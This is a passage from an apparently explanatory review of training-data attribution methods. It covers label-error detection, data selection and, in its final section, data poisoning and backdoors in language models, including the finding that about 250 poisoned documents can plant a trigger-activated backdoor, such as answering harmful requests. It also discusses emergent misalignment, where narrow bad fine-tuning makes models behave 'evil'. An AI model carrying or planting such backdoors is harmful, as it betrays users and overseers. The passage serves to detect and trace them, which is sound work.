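For TRAK, the correction is only the change of loss. For the other two methods, it also includes selecting the top ten tokens, but this step mattered much less here than with the invented facts, changing the fall by at most six points in either direction. In practice, developers would also struggle to choose how many tokens to keep, because they don't know the right answer in advance. All the test questions for the invented facts had one-token answers, so the results may not extend to longer answers.

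### The comparison with keyword search

BM25, a keyword search method, did well on Yu and colleagues' invented facts. Every function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents that taught it, so BM25 could find those documents without any information about the model. Yu and colleagues point out that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about BM25, but differed in their data, questions and tasks all at once.

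To make keyword search harder, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the texts shared fewer words with the test items. The table shows the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50, for three open language models.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
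|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of the model's internal states | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS (gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | Not run |

Gradient-based methods clearly beat keyword search in this test, but their advantage over comparing internal states, which requires no gradients, disappeared in the largest model. When the test kept the original names, the simple methods often did better.

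Sindlinger and colleagues' results also depend on shared words. BM25 found reflexives perfectly because the two test sentences differed only in "himself" and "herself", so it only had to match the right pronoun. For facts, subtracting the incorrect sentence removed useful information. If the test sentences are "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtraction leaves only the countries, so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 did much better with the correct sentence alone.

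Keyword search is therefore a sensible first step for a question about a particular name or phrase. It is less useful for explaining a difference between two models, because it ranks the same documents in the same order for both. It also doesn't show whether a document improved or worsened a model's performance.

### Filtering and selecting training data

To test filtering, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method found them. They repeated the test after adding safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The scores in the table reflect both the share of unsafe examples a method finds and the share of its selections that are unsafe. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less.

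| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, Pythia (1 billion) | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| LESS, Pythia (1 billion) | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of internal states, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard (safety classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often confused a refusal with the unsafe answer it resembled, while the best dedicated classifiers lost hardly any accuracy. Developers who already know what kind of text to remove may be better off with a classifier. Attribution still found data that mattered, since the model became safer when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained it.

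The results for choosing training data were weaker. For pretraining, Jiao and colleagues took a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained it for another 200 steps on the data that each method selected. At the earlier of two checkpoints, the average score on seven benchmarks was 46.7 with random data and 47.6 with gradient similarity, which took 11 times as much computation. A simple classifier for educational text reached 47.7 with 7% more computation than random selection. At the later checkpoint, the classifier scored highest, at 50.6, compared with 50.3 for gradient similarity and 49.8 for random data. These differences are small and could partly reflect chance.

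For fine-tuning, they selected instruction data for an eight-billion-parameter model, with one of three benchmarks as the target each time.

| Selection method | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Keyword search | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Weighted similarity of internal states | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
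| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

Both gradient-based methods did slightly worse than random selection on every benchmark. Their scores may still have been correct. As the earlier example of duplicate data sources showed, picking the highest-scoring items can produce a redundant set even when each score is correct. But the results show that a developer could use 11 times the computation and get no better results.

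### Measuring a trait instead of a loss

A developer who wants to know why a model has become malicious usually has to pick a malicious answer and attribute the loss on it to training data. That loss depends on every word in the answer, including words that have nothing to do with malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures the trait directly, as a direction in the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The method uses the ordinary influence formula, but replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the activation in that direction.

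In one test, a model trained on misaligned opinions gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. *Concept Influence* linked it to data about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, which came mostly from the harmful half of the training set.

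Kowal and colleagues tested *Concept Influence* on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, and models with seven and eight billion parameters. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the most or least influential, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were. Choosing examples with *Concept Influence* changed these ratings more effectively than choosing them with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on its most influential examples gave a score roughly ten times as high.

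This is both a retraining test and a task test, but it checks only the predicted direction of the effect, not its size. A language model judged the outcome, so the results also depend on what it classifies as evil.

Much faster methods sometimes did nearly as well. The simplest, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter, measures how strongly each training text activates the chosen direction, without computing gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while *Concept Influence* took 1,170 seconds. The filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in a set of incorrect mathematics solutions, where nothing in the text looks evil.

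On real conversations, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on the full OpenAssistant dataset, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations, raised the model's conversational score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave the same conversational score but an evil score of 0.8. *Concept Influence* was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, but within the margin of error, when Kowal and colleagues kept a very small share of the data. It was better when they kept more than 10%.

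### Disagreement between methods

If several methods gave the same ranking, developers could at least choose the fastest. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to eight billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Each method was based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words.

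Methods in the same family tended to treat the same documents as similar, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Methods from different families agreed little. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. The pattern was broadly the same across models and datasets.

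Even within a family, a good result on this test does not mean that two methods are interchangeable. Gradient similarity could often predict the pairwise rankings of an influence function that used the Hessian, although the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. The predictor was fitted separately for each test item and could reverse the order of the scores. Most likely, the two methods ranked documents in a similar order for some test items and in roughly the opposite order for others. A developer using one in place of the other could then mistake harmful data for helpful data.

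Kowal and colleagues also found that methods based on a trait direction agreed more with one another than the gradient-free ones did with influence functions. Neither study's comparison of rankings shows which method is right, and two methods that agree can share the same error. When methods disagree, a team's conclusion may depend on which one it chose. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit this by trying several methods and reporting the one that supports the claim they want to make.

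### Explaining a model or choosing its data

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution is distinctively valuable for explaining why documents helped. A ranking of documents applies to the run that produced it. Documents that helped a model learn a skill may add nothing once it has the skill, and others may become useful only later, so the documents that have been most influential so far are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. But if attribution shows that certain documents helped because of a property such as their structure or subject, developers can test that property on new data and use it to build a filter that takes little compute.

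Their main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) of toxic text in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores mixed three things: common function words, isolated unusual tokens in harmless text, and toxic passages. Coalson and colleagues adjusted the scores to focus on the toxic passages and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens. In models with up to one billion parameters, this reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level without a serious loss of fluency.

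As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, scoring whole documents hid evidence concentrated in a few tokens. The explanation also led to a change that worked, which is stronger support than a plausible list of documents. However, Matlin and colleagues note that the larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanation applies to other data. It also doesn't show that the method beats a simple toxicity classifier once the computation for attribution is counted.

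The case for using attribution to explain training data's effects, rather than to select data, still rests mostly on argument. Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, and they accept that their position fails if filters derived from attribution can't beat simpler filters on new data with the same total computation. Jiao and colleagues' results support the doubts about selecting data directly by attribution score. There is less evidence that the explanations are correct. Even if high-scoring documents share a pattern that people can understand, that pattern may not be why the documents affected the model.

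### Scale and training stage

Most of the better results come from fine-tuning, where the training set is small and researchers often know which documents the model learned a particular thing from. Pretraining is harder to study. Sindlinger and colleagues trained from scratch, but only small models, and Jiao and colleagues' pretraining experiments covered only 200 steps of data selection. MAGIC, which was very accurate for fine-tuning, failed over the full training run in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

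Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In Jiao and colleagues' test of facts, the simple product of gradients found 47% of the supporting texts in the one-billion-parameter Llama model but only 23% in the eight-billion-parameter one. Comparing internal states was more accurate in the larger model than in the smaller one. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

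For larger models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Ruis and colleagues, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. The 2023 study that applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters compared its estimates with the PBRF rather than with retraining results.

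None of the retraining tests discussed here uses a language model with more than eight billion parameters or covers the full sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning behind today's most capable models. These studies therefore don't test how accurate attribution is for changes in such models.

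## How is ordinary learning difficulty recognised?

Some training examples are hard for a model to learn even though nobody has tampered with them. They often have large gradients, and therefore large influence scores, so developers who investigate a drop in performance are likely to come across them. The right response depends on why an example is hard. Developers should correct a wrong label, but they should usually keep a rare, correct example and may want to collect more like it. There are five common sources of difficulty:

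- *Rare examples* are correct but have few others like them in the data. A photograph of a familiar object from an unusual angle is one case.
- *Ambiguous examples* don't contain enough information to settle the label. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, give a case from WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't, and one of them has to be at work at 10 am. Either name fits.
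- *Complex examples* take more data or a more flexible model to learn. In a training set that mixes handwritten digits with colour photographs, the photographs are the complex examples.
- *Accidental label errors* are mistakes by the people or programs that label the data. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" labelled as negative in a collection of film reviews.
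- *Examples outside the intended distribution* do not belong in the dataset at all, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, distinguish these from rare examples, which the intended source of the data could have produced.

It is sometimes unclear whether an example is mislabelled or only difficult to learn. Suppose that 1% of patients with certain test results have a disease. A correct record of a patient who has the disease looks the same as the record of a healthy patient wrongly labelled as having it. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, count an example as mislabelled if its label is sufficiently improbable given its features, so their definition could treat the correct record as an error. They also point out that when a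 dataset has only a few examples of some kind and their labels conflict, the data alone may not show whether any of the labels is wrong.

### Signals from the training run

Most ways of recognising difficulty use the model's predictions for each training example after every *epoch* (one pass through the training data). They compare these predictions with the example's label in the dataset, which may be wrong.

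- *Loss over time.* For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the dataset's label. A large network can eventually fit even wrong labels, so the final loss may be small for every example. Researchers therefore average the loss over epochs, or record the *learning time*, the epoch after which the model always gets the example right.
- *Confidence and variability.* Confidence is the mean of p over all epochs, and variability is its standard deviation.
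- *Margin.* This is the model's score for the dataset's label minus its highest score for any other label, added up over epochs. A negative margin means that the model favours another label.
- *Forgetting events.* These are the times when the model goes from getting the example right to getting it wrong.
- *Prediction depth.* Researchers train a simple classifier on the internal values at each layer of the network, and record the earliest layer at which the classifier gets the example right. Harder examples need more layers.

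The table shows invented values of p for three examples in a task with two possible labels.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Confidence | Variability | Average loss | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 2 |
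| Mislabelled | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.44 | 0 |

The model soon predicts the easy example's label with high confidence, keeps changing its prediction for the ambiguous one, and consistently gives the mislabelled one's label a low probability. However, a rare but correctly labelled example could produce the same numbers as the mislabelled one, because the model at first applies the pattern it learned from more common examples.

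The numbers also depend on how long training lasts. If the model memorised the wrong label over two more epochs, with p rising to 0.60 and then 0.90, the mislabelled example's variability would rise to 0.31. It would then look more ambiguous than the ambiguous example does in the table.

Swayamdipta and colleagues map a dataset by plotting confidence against variability, a method they call cartography. The map has three regions: *easy-to-learn* (high confidence, low variability), *hard-to-learn* (low confidence, low variability) and *ambiguous* (high variability). They report that hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled. But the regions only partly match the sources of difficulty. The sentence about Aaron and Samuel is in the hard-to-learn region, although its problem is ambiguity. Another sentence says that Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty because one of the two women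 was in an exclusive relationship. The dataset wrongly gives Kayla as the woman in the relationship, yet the sentence is in the ambiguous region.

Difficult examples can also be valuable. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested it on WinoGrande and on a separate set of similar problems.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande (%) | Accuracy on the separate set (%) |
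|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the third of examples with the lowest confidence gave better results on both tests than training on a random third, even though the low-confidence third contained label errors. A developer who deleted every low-confidence example would therefore lose useful data along with the errors. Easy examples matter too, since training failed when it used only a small set of highly variable examples.

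### Self-influence and label errors

*Self-influence* is the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. The formula is the usual one for influence, with the training gradient also taking the place of the test gradient:

self-influence of z ≈ (1/n) g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Self-influence estimates how much a model's loss on a training example would rise if developers retrained the model without that example. The rise is small for a typical example, because similar examples teach the model the same thing. It is often large for a mislabelled example, because the other examples support a different label.

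Ranking examples by loss takes much less computation, so self-influence is only worthwhile if it adds something. A linear model with squared-error loss shows what it adds. There, the formula simplifies to

self-influence = 2 × loss × leverage

where leverage measures how unusual the example's inputs are. In the earlier example of fitting a mean, every number has the same leverage, so self-influence and loss give the same ranking. With more varied inputs, the rankings can differ. Suppose a typical example with a wrong label has a loss of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.01, while a rare, correct example has a loss of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.2. Their self-influences are 0.01 and 0.04. Loss ranks the wrong label first, but self-influence ranks the rare example first.

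Even so, self-influence did better than loss in an early test. Koh and Liang changed the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence, in order of loss, or at random. Checking by self-influence found the wrong labels soonest. Garima and colleagues' search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, described earlier, also ranked images by self-influence, using TracIn's version of it.

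In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) looked for errors already in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They judged 16 of the 20 images with the highest self-influence to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Several were malformed digits, such as 7s that looked more like 4s or 9s. These images are worth checking by hand, but self-influence did not separate the errors from the ambiguous cases. They also argue that self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis than loss, but do not compare the two experimentally.

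High scores can be useful without a person checking each example. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes work by Braun and colleagues, who automatically gave less weight to medical images with outlying influence scores. The resulting models were more accurate and more robust.

Another way to find wrong labels is to measure how much each training example contributes to a model's test errors. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) simulated labelling bias, in which annotators make more mistakes with one group than with another, by relabelling 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s. They trained a small network to distinguish the two digits, then calculated how much each training image contributed to the network's errors on test images.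 This calculation requires test images with correct labels.

The method worked well on the digits. For one misclassified 9, all ten of the most harmful training images were 9s that had been relabelled. When the researchers averaged the scores over all the misclassified images and set a threshold, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones.

The method worked less well on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a larger network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. They compare this with a base rate of 20%. At that rate, ten random images would include three or more wrong labels about a third of the time. The true base rate was lower, because they changed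 only positive labels. If half the X-rays were positive, the base rate was 10%, and the probability of three or more was about 7%. Either way, this single case is weak evidence. Across all the errors, wrongly labelled images tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped with those of correctly labelled images much more than in the digit experiment.

Some of the other harmful X-rays contained odd patterns or artefacts, so the method may have detected unusual images as well as wrong labels. The researchers also suggest that the network may not have fully learned the task, and that using the Hessian of only its last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

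### Comparing the detectors

George and colleagues compared ten ways of finding label errors, including loss, margin, forgetting events, TracIn and self-influence, on 19 text and tabular datasets. They used linear models and boosted decision trees rather than deep networks. In one set of experiments, each example had a 30% chance of receiving a random label. In the other, imperfect automatic rules assigned the labels. For example, a rule might mark any message containing certain words as spam.

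AGRA, which checks whether an example's gradient points in a different direction from the average gradient of other examples, did somewhat better than the other methods, but the results overlapped a lot and no method was clearly the best. On most datasets, correcting the 10% of labels that a detector rated most likely to be wrong improved the final model more than correcting a random 10%. The benchmark therefore supports using these methods to decide which labels to check, but gives little reason to prefer self-influence to a simpler signal.

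Errors produced by rules were harder to deal with than random ones, because they follow patterns that a model can learn. If a rule labels every message containing the word "free" as spam, the wrong labels among those messages are consistent with one another. Success with random errors did not predict success with errors from rules. This weakens the evidence from the spam test, which used random errors.

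Automatic deletion usually improved the final model when the researchers had a clean validation set for choosing how many examples to delete. When the validation set contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, deletion brought no improvement, and deleting nothing usually appeared to be the best choice. George and colleagues suggest that developers who have clean data might do better to train on it directly. Most detectors also removed too many examples from the smaller classes, which are harder to learn because they have few examples.

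A detector can also learn to recognise wrong labels. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, deliberately mislabelled some of the photographs in a collection and recorded p for each image at every epoch. They then trained a second network to identify the wrong labels from these records. They report that it could find wrong labels in other image collections without further training. However, its only input was each image's history of p, so it could not distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one with the same history.

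### Telling the kinds apart

Seedat and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty, mostly using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered some of the data in one way at a time and measured how well each method found the altered examples. To create label errors, they assigned wrong labels at random in some experiments and plausible wrong labels in others, such as "truck" for a car. They simulated rare examples by zooming in or cutting off part of the image. They also replaced some images with ones from an unrelated dataset.

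Methods based on confidence, variability or margin performed best overall, and their rankings were among the most consistent between runs. Random label errors and unrelated images were much easier to find than plausible label errors or rare examples. A method that compared each image with typical members of its class did very well on plausible label errors. All the methods became less accurate as the share of altered examples grew.

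But a method that finds rare examples in one experiment and label errors in another can't necessarily tell them apart, and it is likely to confuse them in a dataset that contains both. Seedat and colleagues state that these methods cannot show which kind of difficulty is present. The table lists the main confusions to expect from how each signal works.

| Signal | Kinds it can confuse |
|---|---|
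| Average loss, confidence or margin | Label errors with rare, complex and out-of-distribution examples |
| Variability | Ambiguous examples with label errors that the model memorises during training |
| Forgetting events | Label errors that the model learns late with easy examples, since it forgets neither often |
| Prediction depth | Label errors with complex examples |
| Self-influence | Label errors with rare and out-of-distribution examples |

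To separate some of these kinds, Maini and colleagues divide the training set into two random halves and train a network on the first until it gets every example right. They then continue training on the second half alone and test the network on the first half after each epoch. An example's *second-split forgetting time* is the epoch after which the network never gets it right again.

Whether the network forgets an example from the first half, and how quickly, depends on the similar examples in the second half. If a photograph of a cat in the first half is labelled "dog", the network soon stops predicting "dog" for it, because the second half contains many similar cats with the correct label. A rare example has few or no similar examples in the second half, so little there contradicts its label and the network forgets it slowly. Complex examples have many similar examples with the same label,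 so the network usually keeps classifying them correctly. Maini and colleagues prove versions of these results for a simple linear model.

Experiments with real images mostly followed the same pattern. When digits were combined with CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples, but forgetting times separated the two groups well. In another experiment, some subgroups within each class were much smaller than others. Learning time was closely related to subgroup size, while forgetting time was not. Developers therefore need both forgetting time to identify label errors and learning time to help find the rare and complex examples among the rest.

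They also compared several signals on five datasets after changing 10% of the labels at random. The table gives the probability that each signal ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Learning time | Epochs correct | Average confidence | Forgetting events | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
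|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

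According to the paper, second-split forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. Used alone, however, it beat all four signals from ordinary training only on Imagenette. Combining it with learning time gave the best or equal best result in every case. Forgetting events did worse than chance on three datasets, probably because the network learned many of the wrong labels so late that it had little time to forget them.

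The advantage of forgetting time is clearer when developers delete data. Removing the CIFAR-10 examples that the network learned last made a retrained model less accurate than removing random ones, which suggests that many of the late-learned examples were rare and useful. When the data contained label errors, removing the examples that the network forgot first improved accuracy.

Forgetting time can also be misleading. In a task with only horses and aeroplanes, the network quickly forgot aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. These images were correctly labelled, but the network had apparently learned to rely on the background. The network also forgets nothing if the learning rate in the second half of the procedure is too low, and may forget almost everything if it is too high.

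George and colleagues describe another approach, which can separate rare examples from ambiguous ones by adding altered copies of the training examples. The copies give the model more data to learn from when an example is rare, so its predictions should improve. They do not help when an example is ambiguous, because they lack the same information as the original.

These methods are harder to apply to models that generate text. The language-model experiments by Swayamdipta and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues used classifiers, which learn one label for each sentence or pair of sentences. A text generator learns to predict every token, so a document contains many labels, only a few of which may be wrong. Many tokens, such as the name after "My name is", are also unpredictable for harmless reasons. The average loss on a document can therefore hide an error, much as averaging hid the evidence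 for facts in Yu and colleagues' experiments. If a model trains on each document only once, developers also cannot track its predictions across epochs, and would have to test saved checkpoints on the document instead.

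## Can attribution find training data that was manipulated deliberately?

*Poisoned data* is training data that someone has deliberately added or altered to change a model's behaviour. In many experiments, attribution methods have found some or all of the poisoned examples, but the investigator usually already had an example of the bad behaviour. Noticing that behaviour can be harder than tracing it to the data, because poisoning may not lower any score that developers routinely check.

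### How manipulation affects performance measures

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) distinguishes data poisoning attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, those that cause one particular error, and backdoors. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a small pattern in an image. More recent work on language models adds a fourth aim, to slant what a model says about a person or in a certain kind of task.

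| Aim | Example | Effect on ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall performance | A spam filter that does no better than chance | A clear fall |
| Cause one particular error | A face-recognition system that mistakes one person for another | Almost none, unless the test includes that person |
| Plant a backdoor | A language model that answers harmful requests if they contain a certain phrase | Almost none, unless the test includes the phrase |
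| Slant an opinion | A language model that criticises one public figure | Little, unless the test covers that figure |

Attribution scores depend on which measure the investigator chooses. Documents that plant a backdoor have almost no effect on the average loss on a test set that never contains the trigger, so even a perfect attribution method should give them scores near zero on that measure. To find them, the investigator needs a measure that includes the bad behaviour, such as the loss on a bad answer.

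Backdoors sometimes change a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 language models with planted backdoors and compared them with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy, but accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that slanted the model's tone raised it. A developer could use such a shift as a warning sign, but only with a clean version of the same model for comparison. An innocent change to the training data might produce a similar shift.

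### How little poisoned data is needed

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on language models trained from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and used three seeds for each setting. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

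With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in two other experiments. The first used a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. In the second, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often this backdoor worked, and the model scored similarly on standard benchmarks to one fine-tuned without poisoned data.

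These were simple behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

They did not test attribution methods either, but judging by their numbers, any method that averages over a corpus could miss a backdoor. For example, a source of one million documents might contain 250 poisoned ones. If each poisoned document scores 100 for its influence on the bad output and the rest average zero, the source's average score is 0.025. A harmless source whose documents average 0.03, perhaps because they share a few words with the output, would rank higher. Yu and colleagues found the same problem within documents, where averaging over tokens hid the few that stated a fact.

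Retraining on random subsets could miss the backdoor too. Removing a random 1% of the corpus would leave about 247 of the 250 poisoned documents, so every retrained model would probably still have the backdoor. Datamodels and Data Banzhaf often use random halves of the data, which would each contain about 125 poisoned documents. That is close to the 100 that failed to create a backdoor, so many of those models might have no backdoor to attribute. The investigator would have to remove most of the poisoned documents together, and would first need a way to find them.

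### Searching from a known bad output

Security researchers call the search for the data behind a bad output *forensics* or *traceback*. *UTrace* (2024) is about forensics for models that several parties train together. It cites an earlier work, *Poison Forensics*, whose full title contains both terms.

Researchers can also use planted examples to test attribution methods, because they know which examples should score highest. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, planted backdoors in small image classifiers. Some classifiers distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, and others distinguished the letters A and B in CoMNIST, a similar dataset. For MNIST, they poisoned 100 of the 1,000 training images. They then calculated the average influence of the poisoned and clean training images on test images that contained the trigger, and averaged the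 results over 20 models.

On MNIST, every method assigned more influence to the poisoned images than to the clean ones. On CoMNIST, several methods failed to do this, including influence functions and a plain product of gradients at the end of training. TracIn succeeded on both datasets. The results section also reports success for cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions, but the introduction lists it among the methods that failed. CoMNIST was not clearly the harder dataset, since the classifiers were 95–100% accurate on both.

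The investigator in this experiment knew both the trigger and the bad output. K and Søgaard did not examine hard clean images separately. They compared averages for whole groups, so a few hard images with very high scores could have gone unnoticed. A good group average also does not guarantee a usable ranking of individual images. In a separate test, influence-function scores averaged over one set of 20 models had almost no correlation with those averaged over another set of 20. For the checkpoint-based version of TracIn, the rank correlation was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.99 on CoMNIST.

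#### Why well-learned examples score low

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) offers an explanation for such failures. Most gradient-based methods give low scores to training examples that the model predicts confidently, because those examples have small gradients. A trigger can be easy to learn, so by the end of training the poisoned examples may be among those the model predicts most confidently.

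Suppose a model gives the label of a poisoned example a probability of 0.999 and the label of a clean one a probability of 0.9. All else equal, their gradient sizes are proportional to one minus the probability, or 0.001 and 0.1. Suppose also that the poisoned example's gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient, a similarity of 1, while the clean example's similarity is only 0.1. Multiplying size by similarity gives 0.001 for the poisoned example and 0.01 for the clean one, so the clean example scores ten times higher. *Renormalised influence* scales all gradients to the same length, so the scores become 1 and 0.1 and the poisoned example ranks first.

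Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem by adding 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes and labelling the zeros as aeroplanes. The standard methods consistently failed to rank these zeros highly among the training examples that influenced the model's predictions for other zeros. Renormalising improved every method, in some cases raising its score for finding the zeros by a factor of 25. The photographs were an ordinary sample with no group of hard ones, and digits are easy to tell apart from photographs.

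This explanation fits the CoMNIST results. Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of a gradient, and TracIn uses checkpoints from early in training, when the model had not yet learned the trigger well. A product of gradients at the end of training has neither advantage.

#### A test on language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. For the backdoor test, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instruction-answer pairs, 5% of which were poisoned so that a trigger word changed the tone of the answer. They then gave each attribution method a prompt containing the trigger, along with the model's bad answer, and checked how many of the training examples it ranked highest were poisoned.

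They also introduced RepT, which uses the model's internal state instead of the gradients of its parameters. At one layer of the network, RepT records each example's internal state at the last token of the prompt, along with the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state at the first token of the answer. The first describes how the model represents the prompt, and the second describes how its state would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT joins the two into one vector and ranks training examples by how similar their vectors are to that of the bad output.

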